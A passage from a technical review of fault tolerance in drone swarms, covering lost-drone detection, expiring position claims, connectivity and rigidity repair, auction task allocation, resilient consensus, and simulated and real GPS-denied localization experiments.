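Waiting a few more seconds may not be enough, because real losses come in bursts, for instance while a drone is behind a hill. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, simulate bursts with a model in which a link that has just lost a message will probably lose the next one too. With their settings and an average loss of 30%, that probability is 86%. A limit of five seconds would then cause 78 false alarms an hour on each link, compared with one every 34 hours if losses were independent. A designer who knows only the average loss therefore can't choose a sensible waiting time. Relaying messages through the mesh network reduces these false alarms.

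### Letting old claims expire

The drones don't need to agree that a neighbour has failed if its claim to a position expires automatically. In Horaira's *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026), each drone keeps a table of which drone has claimed which position in the formation. A claim's strength halves after every interval *h* unless its owner renews it. After one interval without renewal, any current claim by a working drone overrides it, and after seven it is void. If *h* is five seconds, a failed drone can block a position for at most 35 seconds.

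Horaira proves that this holds however the drones are linked and however many messages they lose. Only a claim's owner can change its time stamp, and other drones pass it on unchanged, so a claim that has travelled around the network for a minute is still marked as a minute old. The proof assumes that all drones count time in the same steps, so real drones would need clocks that roughly agree.

The interval *h* requires the same compromise as the waiting time. If it is short, a working drone may lose its position to a competitor during a burst of lost messages. But permanent claims are far worse. In Horaira's hardest simulations, where radios had a very short range and lost half of all messages, an auction with permanent claims formed the intended shape in 5% of runs, compared with 89% for one with expiring claims and renewed bidding.

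The survivors should also stop using the lost drone's last reported position to correct their own, because the drone may have moved since. They needn't undo earlier corrections, because a distance measured while the drone was working is still good evidence of where its neighbours were. They can still use its last position to locate the gap in the network.

### Restoring the radio links

A network is connected if a message can get from any drone to any other, directly or through relays. Six drones in a row, each within reach only of its immediate neighbors, are connected, but losing any of the middle four splits them. If the row closes into a ring, the group stays connected after any single loss. A network is *k*-connected if it has more than *k* members and stays connected after any *k* − 1 losses. The row is 1-connected and the ring is 2-connected. By Menger's theorem, a network with more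 than *k* members is *k*-connected exactly when there are at least *k* routes with no relays in common between any two drones.

Each drone then needs at least *k* neighbours, but that alone is not enough. Suppose seven drones form two groups of four that share one drone, and all the drones within a group can reach each other directly. Each drone has at least three neighbours, but losing the shared one cuts the network in two.

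*Zero-Shot Scalable Resilience in UAV Swarms* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard test for whether a swarm has split into separate pieces. The test uses a square table with one row and one column per drone. The diagonal holds each drone's number of neighbours, and every other cell holds −1 if the two drones have a link and 0 if they don't. The table's eigenvalues, a set of numbers computed from it, include one zero for each separate piece. For a linked pair and a separate row of three drones, the eigenvalues are 0 and 2 for the pair and 0, 1 and 3 for the row, so there are two zeros and two pieces.

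This test needs a map of the whole network, which no drone has after a split, so the drones in each piece have to act on the information they have. If three drones fly in a row 400 metres apart with a radio range of 500 metres, and the middle one crashes, the outer two are 800 metres apart. Each must fly 150 metres inwards to restore contact. In a larger group, a drone that moves to fill a gap may leave another gap behind it, and Lin and colleagues warn that such moves can set off a cascade.

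Alternatively, all the pieces can head for a meeting point agreed on before the loss. Lin and colleagues assume that the drones have such a point and know the last positions of those destroyed. Without GPS, each piece's estimate of its own position drifts separately. If two pieces' estimates are off by 300 metres in opposite directions, the pieces will gather 600 metres apart, too far for the same radios to reach.

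### Restoring the shape

In the earlier example of four drones with the minimum of five ranges, every pair except C and D has measured its distance. C and D have two ranges each, and A and B have three.

If C crashes, its two ranges disappear, and the other three join A, B and D in a rigid triangle. If A crashes, only the ranges from B to C and from B to D remain. C and D can then swing around B, so the distance between them is unknown. Measuring that distance makes the shape rigid again.

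The same count works for larger groups. If a network of *n* drones has the minimum of 2*n* − 3 ranges and loses a drone with *α* ranges, 2*n* − 3 − *α* remain. The other *n* − 1 drones need 2*n* − 5, so they are *α* − 2 short. *On Enhancing Structural Resilience of Multirobot Coverage Control with Bearing Rigidity* (2025), a paper on robots that measure directions, calls the search for the fewest replacement measurements the "closing ranks" problem.

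When drones measure distances in a plane, the group can always restore rigidity by measuring new ranges among the lost drone's former neighbours. If those neighbours measured all the distances between them, they would form a rigid block, and the lost drone's ranges would not make it any more rigid. The group can then drop redundant measurements until *α* − 2 new ones are left. The repair is therefore local, provided the neighbours are within range of one another, and it is usually small because drones in a minimal network have fewer than four ranges on average.

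Summers, Yu and Anderson, in *Addressing agent loss in vehicle formations and sensor networks*, compare this kind of repair with building in redundancy. For five or more drones in the plane, staying rigid after any single loss takes at least 2*n* − 1 ranges, two more than rigidity alone requires. Six drones can achieve this with eleven ranges if they are split into three pairs, every drone measures its distance to all the others except its partner, and any one of the resulting twelve ranges is dropped. Motevallian, Yu and Anderson, in *Multi-Agent Rigid Formations*, study networks that stay rigid after several losses.

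Measuring redundant ranges uses radio time throughout the flight, whereas repair uses none until a drone fails. But the group's shape can flex until the repair is complete, and drones flying close together may collide before then. Even when a group is rigid, its ranges may also fit a false, folded arrangement. The surviving drones can usually rule this out by using everyone's approximate position from a moment earlier.

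### Losing the only anchor

Most losses make the group's position somewhat less accurate. Losing the only anchor removes the limit on the error.

Suppose four drones are accurate to two metres because one of them has a satellite fix. On its own, each would drift randomly by about 20 metres in ten minutes, so the variance of its error would grow by 40 m² a minute. The group stays accurate to about two metres if it loses one of the three drones without a fix. If the drone with the fix crashes, the three survivors can pool their estimates, and their shared variance grows by a third of the single-drone rate, or 13.3 m² a minute. Their typical error is about 12 metres after ten minutes and 23 after forty, and it keeps growing.

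Another drone can take over as anchor by climbing until it receives satellite signals or by flying back to a known landmark. A designer can also limit how long the group flies without an anchor, so that it turns back while it can still find its way. The group needs to respond in the same way if an anchor loses its satellite fix but keeps transmitting. That anchor has to raise the uncertainty it broadcasts, or its neighbours will keep correcting their own positions using one that is drifting.

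### Dividing the work by auction

Once the links and the shape are restored, the drones can reassign the work. Many groups do this by auction. Each drone calculates how well it could do a task and sends the others that figure as its bid, and the highest bid wins. *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced a version that needs no auctioneer, called the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Each drone builds a list of tasks, adding whichever one raises its score most, and then compares bids with its neighbours. If it has lost a task, it drops that task and everything it added afterwards, because the later bids assumed that it would do the lost task.

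Suppose a crashed drone leaves two strips to search, and two survivors are close enough to take over. All four lie on a line. From west to east, they are drone B, the west strip, drone A and the east strip, with flight times of 10, 15 and 20 seconds between them. A strip earns 100 points minus the number of seconds until a drone arrives. (The example ignores the time it takes to search a strip.)

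| | Bid for west strip | Bid for east strip |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, drone A | 85 | 50 |
| Round 1, drone B | 90 | 55 |
| Round 2, drone A | none | 80 |
| Round 2, drone B | 90 | 55 |

In the first round, A adds the west strip because it is nearer. A would then reach the east strip only after 50 seconds, so it bids 50. B could reach the west strip in 10 seconds and the east strip in 45, so it wins both. A drops both strips and bids again. Without the detour to the west, A can reach the east strip in 20 seconds, and its bid of 80 beats B's 55, so A gets the east strip and B keeps the west. If A had kept its old bid for the east strip, B would have flown to both.

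Choi and colleagues proved that the bidding always ends with no task assigned twice, provided, essentially, that a task's score for a drone does not rise because the drone has taken on other tasks. They also proved a lower limit on how good the result is compared with the best possible assignment.

A proof that drones will agree is of little use if their messages don't arrive. Two drones may both fly to the same strip, or each may leave it to the other. In a search for a missing person, covering a strip twice wastes battery, but the person may be in a strip that neither drone searches. Lott and Honary simulated four robots with ten targets and found that a version of the bundle algorithm designed for delayed messages became unstable or failed to produce a usable assignment as communication got worse. They also tested a method in which each robot calculates the whole assignment itself, so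 robots with the same data reach the same answer without negotiating. This method kept working in every condition they tried. The simulation never dropped the messages that prevent collisions, so it can't show how safely drones using any of these methods would fly over a bad link.

Positions in a formation can also be tasks. Horaira ranks them so that, for every *K*, the first *K* are spread across the whole shape. Drones prefer higher-ranked positions, so gaps fall where they matter least, and no one has to count the surviving drones. When *K* drones fill the first *K* positions, the largest distance from any point of the shape to the nearest filled position is at most twice the minimum possible with *K* drones.

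### Agreeing when some reports are false

So far, the drones have either sent accurate values or stopped sending. A spoofed or faulty drone may keep sending false values, and a group that averages every value it receives will follow that drone. Suppose a drone proposes a common altitude of 100 metres, and its neighbours propose 98, 101, 103, 104 and 500. The average of all six is about 168 metres.

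A simple defence is to discard extreme values. If each drone has at most *F* neighbours that report falsely, it drops the *F* highest values above its own and the *F* lowest below it (or all the values on a side that has fewer than *F*), then averages the rest with its own. With *F* = 1, the drone in the example drops 500 and 98 and gets 102 metres. The drones repeat this until they agree. A false value that isn't discarded can shift the result, but not outside the range of the honest drones' starting values.

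Drones that discard extreme values need more links, and *k*-connectivity is the wrong test for whether they have enough. Suppose a network has two groups of ten drones, and each drone exchanges values with everyone in its own group and exactly one drone in the other. The network stays connected after any nine losses. But if one group starts at 100 metres and the other at 120, each drone receives only one value from the other group and discards it as extreme. The groups never agree, even though no drone is sending false values.

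A mathematical condition called robustness does guarantee agreement. For any two groups in the network with no drones in common, at least one must contain a drone with 2*F* + 1 or more neighbours outside that group. With one false reporter (*F* = 1), five drones that can all hear each other meet this condition, but four don't.

The method limits the effect of a false report, but the agreed value may still be wrong. If most drones share an error, a drone with the right value is the outlier. For example, if a group has drifted 200 metres and one drone picks up a satellite fix, the others discard its correct report because it looks just like a spoofed one. The method also fails if one transmitter can pose as several drones, because the number of false reporters then exceeds *F*.

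### How much spare drones help

If each of *N* drones works with probability *r*, independently of the others, and the task needs at least *k* of them, the probability of success is

*P* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) *r*ⁱ (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *N*

where C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* drones out of *N*. Suppose a task needs 16 drones and each fails with probability 5%. The last column adds a 2% chance of a common-cause failure that disables the whole group.

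| Drones launched | Success, independent failures only | Success, with common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 44.0% | 43.1% |
| 18 | 94.2% | 92.3% |
| 20 | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| 24 | over 99.99% | 98.0% |

Adding four spare drones makes an unreliable group very reliable, as long as the failures are independent. When the common cause is included, a group of 20 drones is almost nine times as likely to fail, and adding more drones cannot raise the chance of success above 98%.

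A common cause can make a group less reliable even if it doesn't disable every drone. Suppose strong wind on one day in ten raises each drone's failure rate to 20%, while on other days the rate is 3.3%. The average is still 5%, but 20 drones now succeed only 96.3% of the time, not the 99.7% an operator would expect from the average alone, because the failures cluster on windy days.

### Drones that fail without falling silent

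Researchers often say that swarms are inherently robust because they have many members and no central computer. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, examined this claim for a group of wheeled robots that stay together by radio and surround a beacon. They considered each of six faults in combination with each of five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect on the group, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects.

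A robot that failed completely did the least harm, because the others drove around it. Robots that could no longer move but kept transmitting caused the serious problems. In this design, a robot turns back when it loses contact with a neighbour whose signal few others still receive. The others therefore keep turning back for a stranded robot that is still transmitting, which may stop the group from reaching its target.

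Winfield and Nembrini still concluded that swarms are robust, partly because a distributed system has no single point of failure. That is true of its structure, but identical robots run the same software, so they all share any programming error. Their analysis covered random faults in individual robots, not design errors.

Bjerknes and Winfield came to a less favourable conclusion in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*. They had ten small wheeled robots move towards a beacon as a group, disabled one or two, and measured how long the rest took to get clear of them. The baseline is the time the group would need to leave a disabled robot behind if the failure didn't slow the group down.

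| Fault | Average time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with dead motors only | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with dead motors only | 1,279 seconds (the group reached the beacon in six of ten runs) |

They then calculated that adding more of these robots would make the group less reliable. Larger groups moved more slowly and had further to go to leave a failed member behind, so the time to get clear grew in proportion to the number of robots, as did the number of failures per hour. With 40 robots that each ran for eight hours on average before failing, getting clear took almost an hour, during which more than four would be expected to fail. In the model, the group could tolerate four failures, and its reliability was only about 50%.

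The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that every failure is the worst kind. It also applies a limit observed with ten robots to much larger groups. The task it covers is one that no robot could do alone, which Bjerknes and Winfield distinguish from parallel work, such as searching separate strips, where each robot can finish its own part. The claim that swarms are inherently robust is much more plausible for parallel work, though drones searching separate strips still depend on each other if they share positions.

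Drones also fail differently from wheeled robots. A small drone that loses a motor will often crash, which in these experiments was the milder kind of failure for the group. But a drone with a weak battery may hover and keep transmitting without getting any work done. Its neighbours can't detect the fault by waiting for it to fall silent, and its claims never expire because it keeps renewing them. Horaira's drones give up a position if they make no progress towards it for a set time, which helps as long as the faulty drone's own computer still works. If it doesn't, the neighbours have to compare what the drone reports with what they can measure, such as whether its distance to them changes.

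Millard (2016), in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems*, likewise argues that adding robots can't solve partial failures and that swarms need active ways of dealing with them. Many faults develop slowly, which gives the group a chance to act early. In almost every case tested in *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), resolving potential faults before they hindered the swarm worked at least as well as reacting to them afterwards.

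## Simulation studies of jamming, losses and false reports

In a simulation, researchers know where every drone is, so they can measure the error in its position estimate at every moment. They can also repeat a flight with a single change, such as a missing drone or a neighbour that reports a false position. How well the results apply to real drones depends on which flight conditions the simulation simplifies.

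### Chains that lead back to a known position

The Georgia Tech Research Institute worked for three years on a chain of drones that passes position information into areas without GPS. Its *PNT Chain Technique Could Help UAVs Navigate in a GPS-Denied World* (2022) describes a simulated mission over the Pacific with 16 aircraft, each carrying inertial sensors, a compass, an altimeter and one camera. The aircraft measured their distances to one another by radio and shared their information. They had GPS for part of the mission and sighted two small islands. The institute concluded from this mission and from simulated flights across the United States that sharing information could reduce position errors in areas without GPS more than a hundredfold.

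That figure is hard to interpret, because GTRI gives no error in metres and doesn't specify the flight it used for comparison. A lone drone's drift grows without limit, so the longer the simulated flight, the larger the improvement looks. Pooling can't explain most of the gain, because averaging the independent errors of 16 equally accurate drones reduces the typical error only fourfold. The rest has to come from better information, most obviously the satellite fixes and the islands, which served as anchors. GTRI also says the chain tolerates the loss of aircraft, but gives no figures.

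The maritime search by Yang and colleagues relies on the same kind of chain. Three beacon drones with known positions hover near the beach. Fourteen others, in two squads of seven, search a square of sea three kilometres on each side without satellite signals. Each squad's leader heads for an unsearched area, and its six followers spread out behind it in a zigzag, so that every drone is within 850 metres of two others and can measure its distance to them. The drones can fly at 25 metres per second along each axis and see 400 metres ahead.

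They finished the search in 221.1 seconds with a typical (root-mean-square) position error of 0.45 metres. The searching drones stayed at least 40 metres apart.

A swarm can have a small position error and still search poorly. Yang and colleagues also tried a method that keeps the drones at fixed distances from one another. Its position error was slightly lower, at 0.41 metres, but the followers stayed near the shore and held their leaders back. When the simulation ended after 700 seconds, the group had searched only 56% of the area.

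They also tested how much accuracy is lost by using split covariance intersection to guard against double counting. A Kalman filter that ignored the shared errors, but allowed for extra ranging noise, again had an error of 0.41 metres. But its errors exceeded three times its estimated uncertainty 18 times during the flight, and 57 times when the radios were noisier. With split covariance intersection, the error was four centimetres larger but never exceeded this limit, so the drones could rely on their uncertainty estimates.

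The length of the chain limits how far out the drones can search. Two squads of five got stuck near the middle of the area and had covered 57.5% of it when time ran out. Adding a third squad of seven to the original two, along with a fourth beacon, saved less than two seconds. Yang and colleagues never remove a drone during a flight, but a squad that lost two of its seven members would be as short as the ones that got stuck. The drones that the others line up behind are also fixed in advance. If one in the middle of the chain crashed, the next two would each lose one of the two neighbours they have to stay near.

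### Late messages and drifting beacons

These results come from a simple program in which drones change speed instantly and every message arrives on time. Yang and colleagues then repeated the search in a flight simulator that models how quadcopters accelerate and brake, adding one disturbance at a time.

| Disturbance | Time to finish | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 227.5 s | 0.61 m |
| One drone receives no ranges for 10 seconds | 226.3 s | 0.62 m |
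| 10% of messages lost in bursts | 228.1 s | 0.77 m |
| Reported beacon positions drift by about 1 m | 299.3 s | 1.27 m |
| Messages arrive 50 ms late | 227.0 s | 1.62 m |
| Messages arrive 200 ms late | 228.7 s | 3.35 m |
| Several disturbances together, messages 20 ms late | 302.0 s | 1.68 m |

Late messages did more harm than lost ones. A drone flying at 25 metres per second travels five metres during a 200-millisecond delay, so its neighbours calculate their own positions using its old one. This delay was also the only disturbance that made the drones' uncertainty estimates noticeably unreliable. The true error was larger than the estimates allowed for in 5.7% of cases, compared with at most 0.1% in every other flight.

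Drifting beacons increased the search time the most, by about a third. Because the beacons' positions were less certain, the drones kept larger safety margins and stayed closer together, so the chain could not stretch as far. Wind and gusts made almost no difference.

The swarm finished the search in all 21 simulated flights, and no two searching drones came closer than about 40 metres. But each set of conditions had only one flight, so differences of a second or two mean little, and the flights can't show how often a rare failure would occur.

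### Cooperating drones and lone drones without an anchor

*Cooperative Drift Mitigation for UAV Swarms in GNSS-Denied Environments* (Pânzariu, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, examined what cooperation achieves when no drone has a known position to pass on. It compared drones that only add up their own movements with cooperating drones that also measure the distance and direction to their neighbours. All the drones started from known coordinates and flew a figure of eight at an average of 0.31 metres per second. The errors are averages over the flight.

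| Test | Lone drones | Cooperating drones |
|---|---|---|
| Poor sensors | 5.75 m | 2.46 m |
| Standard sensors | 0.57 m | 0.63 m |
| Very good sensors | 0.12 m | 0.14 m |
| Standard sensors, long flight | 2.89 m | 1.58 m |

With standard sensors, the cooperating drones became more accurate only after about 170 seconds. Errors in the measured distances and directions affect the position estimate from the start, whereas drift takes time to build up.

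The break-even time depends heavily on the standard motion sensor's assumed error, which Pânzariu set at a constant five millimetres per second. That adds up to five metres after 1,000 seconds, which is about the error the lone drones had by then. With less drift, cooperation would take longer to break even. The test with poor sensors also favoured cooperation, because it multiplied the constant motion error by ten but the distance error by only five and the direction error by only two and a half.

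Group size also affected accuracy. On a flight where lone drones had an average error of 0.58 metres, the average error was 1.07 metres for two cooperating drones, 0.60 for four, 0.57 for six and 0.47 for eight.

On a straight flight, the cooperating drones' position estimates ended up more than two metres off, while those of the lone drones were about one metre off. Pânzariu attributes this to the nearly constant distances and directions between drones on such a course. That explains why cooperation didn't help, but not why it made the estimates worse. Extra measurements don't make an estimate worse on average if the drone gives each one the right weight. In this method, each drone treats its neighbours' last reported positions as exact, although they contain errors and are one time step old. The result is therefore a reason for caution about this method, but doesn't show that cooperation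 makes estimates worse on straight flights in general.

### When half the drones vanish

The drones in these position studies all survive. Horaira tested the opposite case, in which drones disappear but the survivors always know their own positions. In his simulation, 34 drones form a picture, such as a star or a heart, in a flat square. The program then removes a random share of them without notifying the rest.

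If half the drones vanish, the 17 survivors should fill the 17 top-ranked positions, which requires many of them to move. When the survivors stayed where they were, they filled only about half of those positions.

Horaira compared his method with an auction with reset, in which claims also expire and drones bid again for free positions. In the auction, a drone always claims the position that scores best, while in his method it chooses at random, with better positions more likely, and can swap positions with a neighbour. He counted a run as a recovery if the drones filled 90% of the high-priority positions within 400 time steps. He ran each case 80 times, with 10% of radio messages lost.

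| | Horaira's method | Auction with reset |
|---|---|---|
| Half the drones lost: runs that recovered | 96% | 96% |
| Half the drones lost: median time | 186 steps | 128 steps |
| Three quarters lost: runs that recovered | 71% | 88% |
| Three quarters lost: median time | 197 steps | 150 steps |

If a step lasts a tenth of a second, as in Horaira's illustration, the median recovery after losing half the drones takes about 19 seconds with his method and 13 with the auction. A central computer with every drone's position and immediate notice of every loss takes less than three seconds. Part of the difference comes from waiting for the lost drones' claims to fade, which takes about 79 steps with Horaira's settings.

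The drop from 96% to 71% is partly due to how he measured success. With 17 survivors, a run still counts as a recovery if one of the 17 positions stays empty. When three quarters of the drones are lost, only eight or nine remain, and one empty position is enough to miss the 90% mark. After the 400 steps, the two methods had on average filled 91% and 92% of the high-priority positions, so the pictures differed much less than the recovery rates.

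Tuning had a larger effect than the choice of method. With settings Horaira chose by hand, his method recovered from the loss of three quarters of the drones in 38% of runs, and the auction did so in 30%. He then had a computer try hundreds of settings on thousands of simulated flights, which raised the rates to those in the table, 71% for his method and 88% for the auction.

But tuning can also make a swarm fragile. When Horaira tuned his method using only two shapes and the two milder of three training conditions, the tuned settings did better in those conditions than the hand-chosen ones. In the hardest conditions, which this tuning left out, the tuned settings never formed the heart in 30 runs, although the heart was one of the two shapes used for tuning. The hand-chosen settings formed it in 63% of runs. The tuning also didn't include real wind or real radios.

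Spare drones helped a lot. With 44 drones for 34 positions, the group typically filled the gaps 37 steps after losing a quarter of its members. The central computer took 64 steps, probably because it moved drones across the whole picture while spares were nearby.

To prevent collisions, a separate rule keeps each drone on its own side of the line halfway between itself and each neighbour, with a small buffer. Drones collided in all 720 runs without this rule, and in none of the same runs with it. They overlapped slightly in five of the 21,088 runs of Horaira's method with the rule, mostly in crowded groups of 150 or 300.

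### Neighbours that report false positions

Alamleh and Pulatov (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware 3D Position Refinement for Multi-UAV Systems*, simulated ten drones in a cube with sides of 50 metres, where up to half of them broadcast false positions. Each drone has a rough position from its own sensors and refines it using its neighbours' reports and its measured distances to them. To detect false reports, it calculates how far away a neighbour should be according to the reported position and compares this with the measured distance:

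*e* = |reported distance − measured distance| / *σ*

trust = exp(−*e*² / 2*λ*²)

*σ* is the typical ranging error, and *λ* sets how strict the test is. If a neighbour reports a position 30 metres away, but the radio measures 18 metres with a typical error of 3 metres, then *e* is 4, and with *λ* = 2 the trust is 0.14. If the radio had measured 27 metres, the trust would be 0.88. The drone averages these scores over time, gives less weight to neighbours with low scores, and ignores those with scores below a set limit.

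Across 100 runs, the honest drones' average error without the trust scores rose from 4.44 metres when no drone lied to 6.99 metres when 40% did. The trust scores prevented much of that increase, keeping the error to 5.19 metres when 40% lied.

This comparison leaves out the simple alternative of ignoring the neighbours. In the study's main experiment, the drones' own estimates were typically off by two to five metres once their sensors had settled, so a drone surrounded by that many false reports might do just as well using only its own estimates.

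In another test, four drones received no position from their own sensors for the first ten time steps, and cooperation helped little during that period. Using their neighbours' data reduced the average error from 9.37 to 8.86 metres and helped in 58% of runs. Once their sensors began providing positions, cooperation reduced the error from 4.54 to 4.04 metres and helped in 99% of runs.

Alamleh and Pulatov attribute the weak start to unfavourable positions and a lack of neighbours in range. The trust test may also contribute. It divides the mismatch between a neighbour's report and the drone's measurement by the ranging error alone, ignoring the uncertainty in the drone's own position estimate. If that estimate is ten metres off, honest neighbours' reports won't match the drone's measurements, and it may distrust the drones that could correct it.

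The test can only detect false positions that contradict the measured distances, which in this simulation are always accurate apart from random noise. If interference shifted every drone's satellite position 500 metres in the same direction, the reported positions would still fit the distances between the drones, and every drone would pass.

### Distances that are missing

Radios may also fail to measure many of the distances between drones. In *Relative Localization of UAV Swarms in GNSS-Denied Conditions*, Lei, Ping and colleagues (2025) placed 50 drones at random in a one-kilometre cube and removed a growing share of the 1,225 distances.

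An older method, MDS-MAP, replaces a missing distance with the length of the shortest route through other drones. This overestimates the distance unless the drones lie in a line. If two drones are each 100 metres from a third, in directions at right angles to each other, the route between them is 200 metres, but they are 141 metres apart. Lei and colleagues instead sort the drones into clusters of near neighbours and estimate the missing distances within each cluster from the pattern of the known ones. They then calculate each cluster's shape and join neighbouring clusters using four drones that belong to both.

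The new method had a lower error than both MDS-MAP and a variant of MDS-MAP that, like the new method, builds small maps first. When 50–80% of the distances were missing, the variant did worse than the original MDS-MAP because errors built up each time it joined two maps. The new method's better estimates of the missing distances therefore seem to matter more than the division into clusters.

With 80% of the distances gone, 245 remain, well above the minimum of 144 for a group of 50 drones to be rigid in three dimensions. But a hill or a jammer could remove most of the distances to the same few drones, which would leave their positions undetermined even if the rest of the group had more than enough measurements.

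The reported error is also a poor guide to how accurately the method finds absolute positions, because Lei and colleagues calculate the group's shape and then use the true positions of four drones to place it on the map.

### What the simulations take for granted

Each simulation makes some part of the problem easier than it would be in flight.

| Study | Timing | Radio | Known positions |
|---|---|---|---|
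| Yang and colleagues | Shared time steps, delays tested separately | Data link covers the whole area | Starting points and beacons |
| Pânzariu | Shared time steps | No lost messages | Starting points |
| Horaira | Shared time steps | Each message lost independently | Every drone's own position, at all times |
| Alamleh and Pulatov | Shared time steps | Fixed range, honest distances | A rough position for each drone, with interruptions |
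| Lei and colleagues | Central schedule | Clear line of sight | Four true positions |

The clustering results depend most on synchronized clocks. In Lei and colleagues' method, one drone transmits and the others measure how long its signal takes to arrive. This one-way ranging works only if the drones' clocks agree very closely. Drones commonly get such precise time from GPS, so the jamming that makes this method necessary could also make it fail. For the maritime search, message delay is the greater problem, as the jump to 3.35 metres shows.

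In the maritime search, losing GPS doesn't affect any other radio signals. Yang and colleagues assume a separate data link that covers the entire search area, and even in their flight simulator it loses no more than 10% of messages. A transmitter that jams satellite signals may also disrupt that link, and their results don't show what the drones would do then. They list competition for radio channels, clock drift and errors in the drones' speed measurements as remaining problems for real flights. Lei and colleagues found another conflict, between data and ranging, because their drones use the same signals for both. When the data signal had more than about a fifth of the ranging signal's power, message errors and position errors rose quickly.

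The 96% recovery rate applies to radios that lose messages independently at random, and bursts of losses would probably lower it. In Horaira's method, a drone's claim to a position starts losing priority after about 18 steps without renewal, or 1.8 seconds if a step is a tenth of a second. If each message has an independent 10% chance of being lost, 18 in a row will almost never be lost. But in a two-second burst of losses, a working drone could lose its position to another.

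Known starting positions matter in both studies, for different reasons. Pânzariu's drones have no anchor to correct their positions against, so any error they all shared at launch would last the whole flight. In the maritime search, the three beacons lie in a straight line along the coast, so the distances to them fit both a position at sea and its mirror image inland. Only the known starting points rule out the inland position.

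Horaira's assumption of exact positions is the hardest to reconcile with the other studies. In his illustration, where each drone has a radius of 25 centimetres, a drone counts as in place if it is within about 38 centimetres of its target, and the collision rule allows for about 3.5 centimetres of unplanned movement. In the maritime search, the typical position error was 45 centimetres even under ideal conditions. Drones may be able to measure their distance to a close neighbour more precisely, but they also need to know where their places in the picture are.

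No study in this group reports figures for drones that disappear while the rest are navigating without satellite signals. A jammed swarm that lost its anchor would have to reassign tasks while its drones' position estimates drifted apart. Two survivors could then fly to the same place while each calculated that it was somewhere else.

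## Experiments with flying drones and other real robots

Small groups of real drones have located one another to within 10 to 20 centimetres without GPS, but only at walking pace or slower, far below the speeds in the simulated search at sea. The experiments also included difficulties that the simulations simplified. Real drones have to take turns on a radio channel, their motors shake the sensors, and their messages are subject to unprogrammed delays.

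### Three drones that measure their distances

Goudar and Schoellig flew three small drones in a triangle 22 times, in three settings: an indoor flight arena, the inside of a metal dome without GPS reception, and a windy spot under trees. Each drone carried a camera, inertial sensors, a ranging radio and a small computer, and did all its calculations on board. The researchers gave a path to only one drone, the leader. The two followers had to estimate their own positions and steer to keep the three distances between the drones at set values.

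Each drone used its camera and inertial sensors to estimate its movement 30 times a second. Distance measurements were less frequent, because only two drones at a time could use the ranging radio. The drones took turns in fixed time slots, and the whole team made 12 measurements a second. They shared the results over Wi-Fi, along with their estimated positions and uncertainties. If a neighbour's position never arrived, the drone discarded the distance that went with it. If a distance arrived late, the software went back to the time of the measurement, added the distance, and corrected the later positions.

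Late messages did much less harm here than in the simulated sea search because the drones flew slowly. In the measured straight flights, they reached at most 0.4 metres per second, so a neighbour would move no more than eight centimetres during a 200-millisecond delay.

The arena has a motion-capture system, a set of fixed cameras that track the drones precisely. Goudar and Schoellig used it to measure the errors in eight flights, five along a straight line and three around a circle. The circular flights gave these averages:

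| Quantity | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Position of first follower | 0.10 m |
| Position of second follower | 0.10 m |
| Distance from leader to first follower | 0.20 m |
| Distance from leader to second follower | 0.22 m |
| Distance between the followers | 0.10 m |

They then gave the recorded data to a central program that could use the measurements from the whole flight at once. It located the same two drones to within 0.09 and 0.10 metres, so dividing the calculation among the drones barely reduced accuracy. The radios were only precise to about 0.1 metres.

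The followers made larger errors in keeping their distance from the leader than in estimating their own positions. They could only react to the leader's last reported position, and on a circle, a small wobble by the leader causes a larger swing in a drone further out.

The leader took its own position from the motion-capture system, so it was an almost perfect anchor, and the ten-centimetre errors apply to followers with such a leader. Goudar and Schoellig used motion capture for the leader only when taking measurements. Their video shows flights without it, but they give no errors for those flights, for faster flights, for the dome or for the trees. In all three settings, each drone used an altimeter to hold a constant height, which left only the horizontal position to control. The drones had no way to avoid obstacles.

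The drones held the formation in all 22 flights, but 22 flights are too few to rule out a fairly high failure rate. If one flight in eight failed on average, 22 successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time.

Goudar and Schoellig compared their method with an older steering method that corrects the distances without considering how uncertain they are. The older method held the formation less well than theirs in simulation, and it became unreliable in real flight because it handled delays in computing and communication poorly.

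A larger group would reach the limits of the radio channel before it ran out of computing power. One drone's calculation time rose only slightly when its computer was connected to a growing number of simulated neighbours. But the whole team can make only 12 distance measurements a second. Three drones can therefore measure each of their three distances four times a second. Twenty drones need at least 37 distances to be rigid in the plane, so each distance would be measured only about every three seconds. The drones would have to rely on their cameras between measurements or use a faster radio schedule.

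Larger groups had already flown without ranging. In 2017, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania flew a dozen quadrotors (drones with four rotors), each of which tracked its own movement with a camera and inertial sensors. The drones needed neither GPS nor motion capture, but without measurements of the distances between them, a drone whose position estimate drifted from the others' got no correction from them.

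### Finding neighbours by their lights

Radio can measure the distance to a neighbouring device, and a camera can add the direction. *CREPES-X* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines both sensors with inertial sensors and a ring of infrared lights in a cube no more than six centimetres on each side. The lights flicker in a pattern that identifies the device. When another device sees them, it can combine the direction from its camera with the distance from its radio to get the neighbour's relative position at once. The devices don't have to fly special manoeuvres or track points on the ground, and errors don't build up over time because every estimate can start from a fresh sighting.

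If an obstacle hides two devices from each other, they can use a third device that sees both, since all of them share their measurements over Wi-Fi. This works as long as lines of sight connect the whole group, directly or through other devices.

Li and colleagues tested five devices in a hall measuring 10 by 20 metres, with motion capture as the reference.

| Test | Average speed | Position error |
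|---|---|---|
| Carried by people, clear view | 0.3–1.0 m/s | 6.5–8.1 cm |
| Carried by people, among obstacles | 0.4–0.9 m/s | 5.3–7.5 cm |
| Two devices swung by hand, three at rest | 1.4–2.2 m/s | 14–22 cm |
| On two drones and three ground robots, clear view | 0.9–1.1 m/s | 10.5–10.7 cm |
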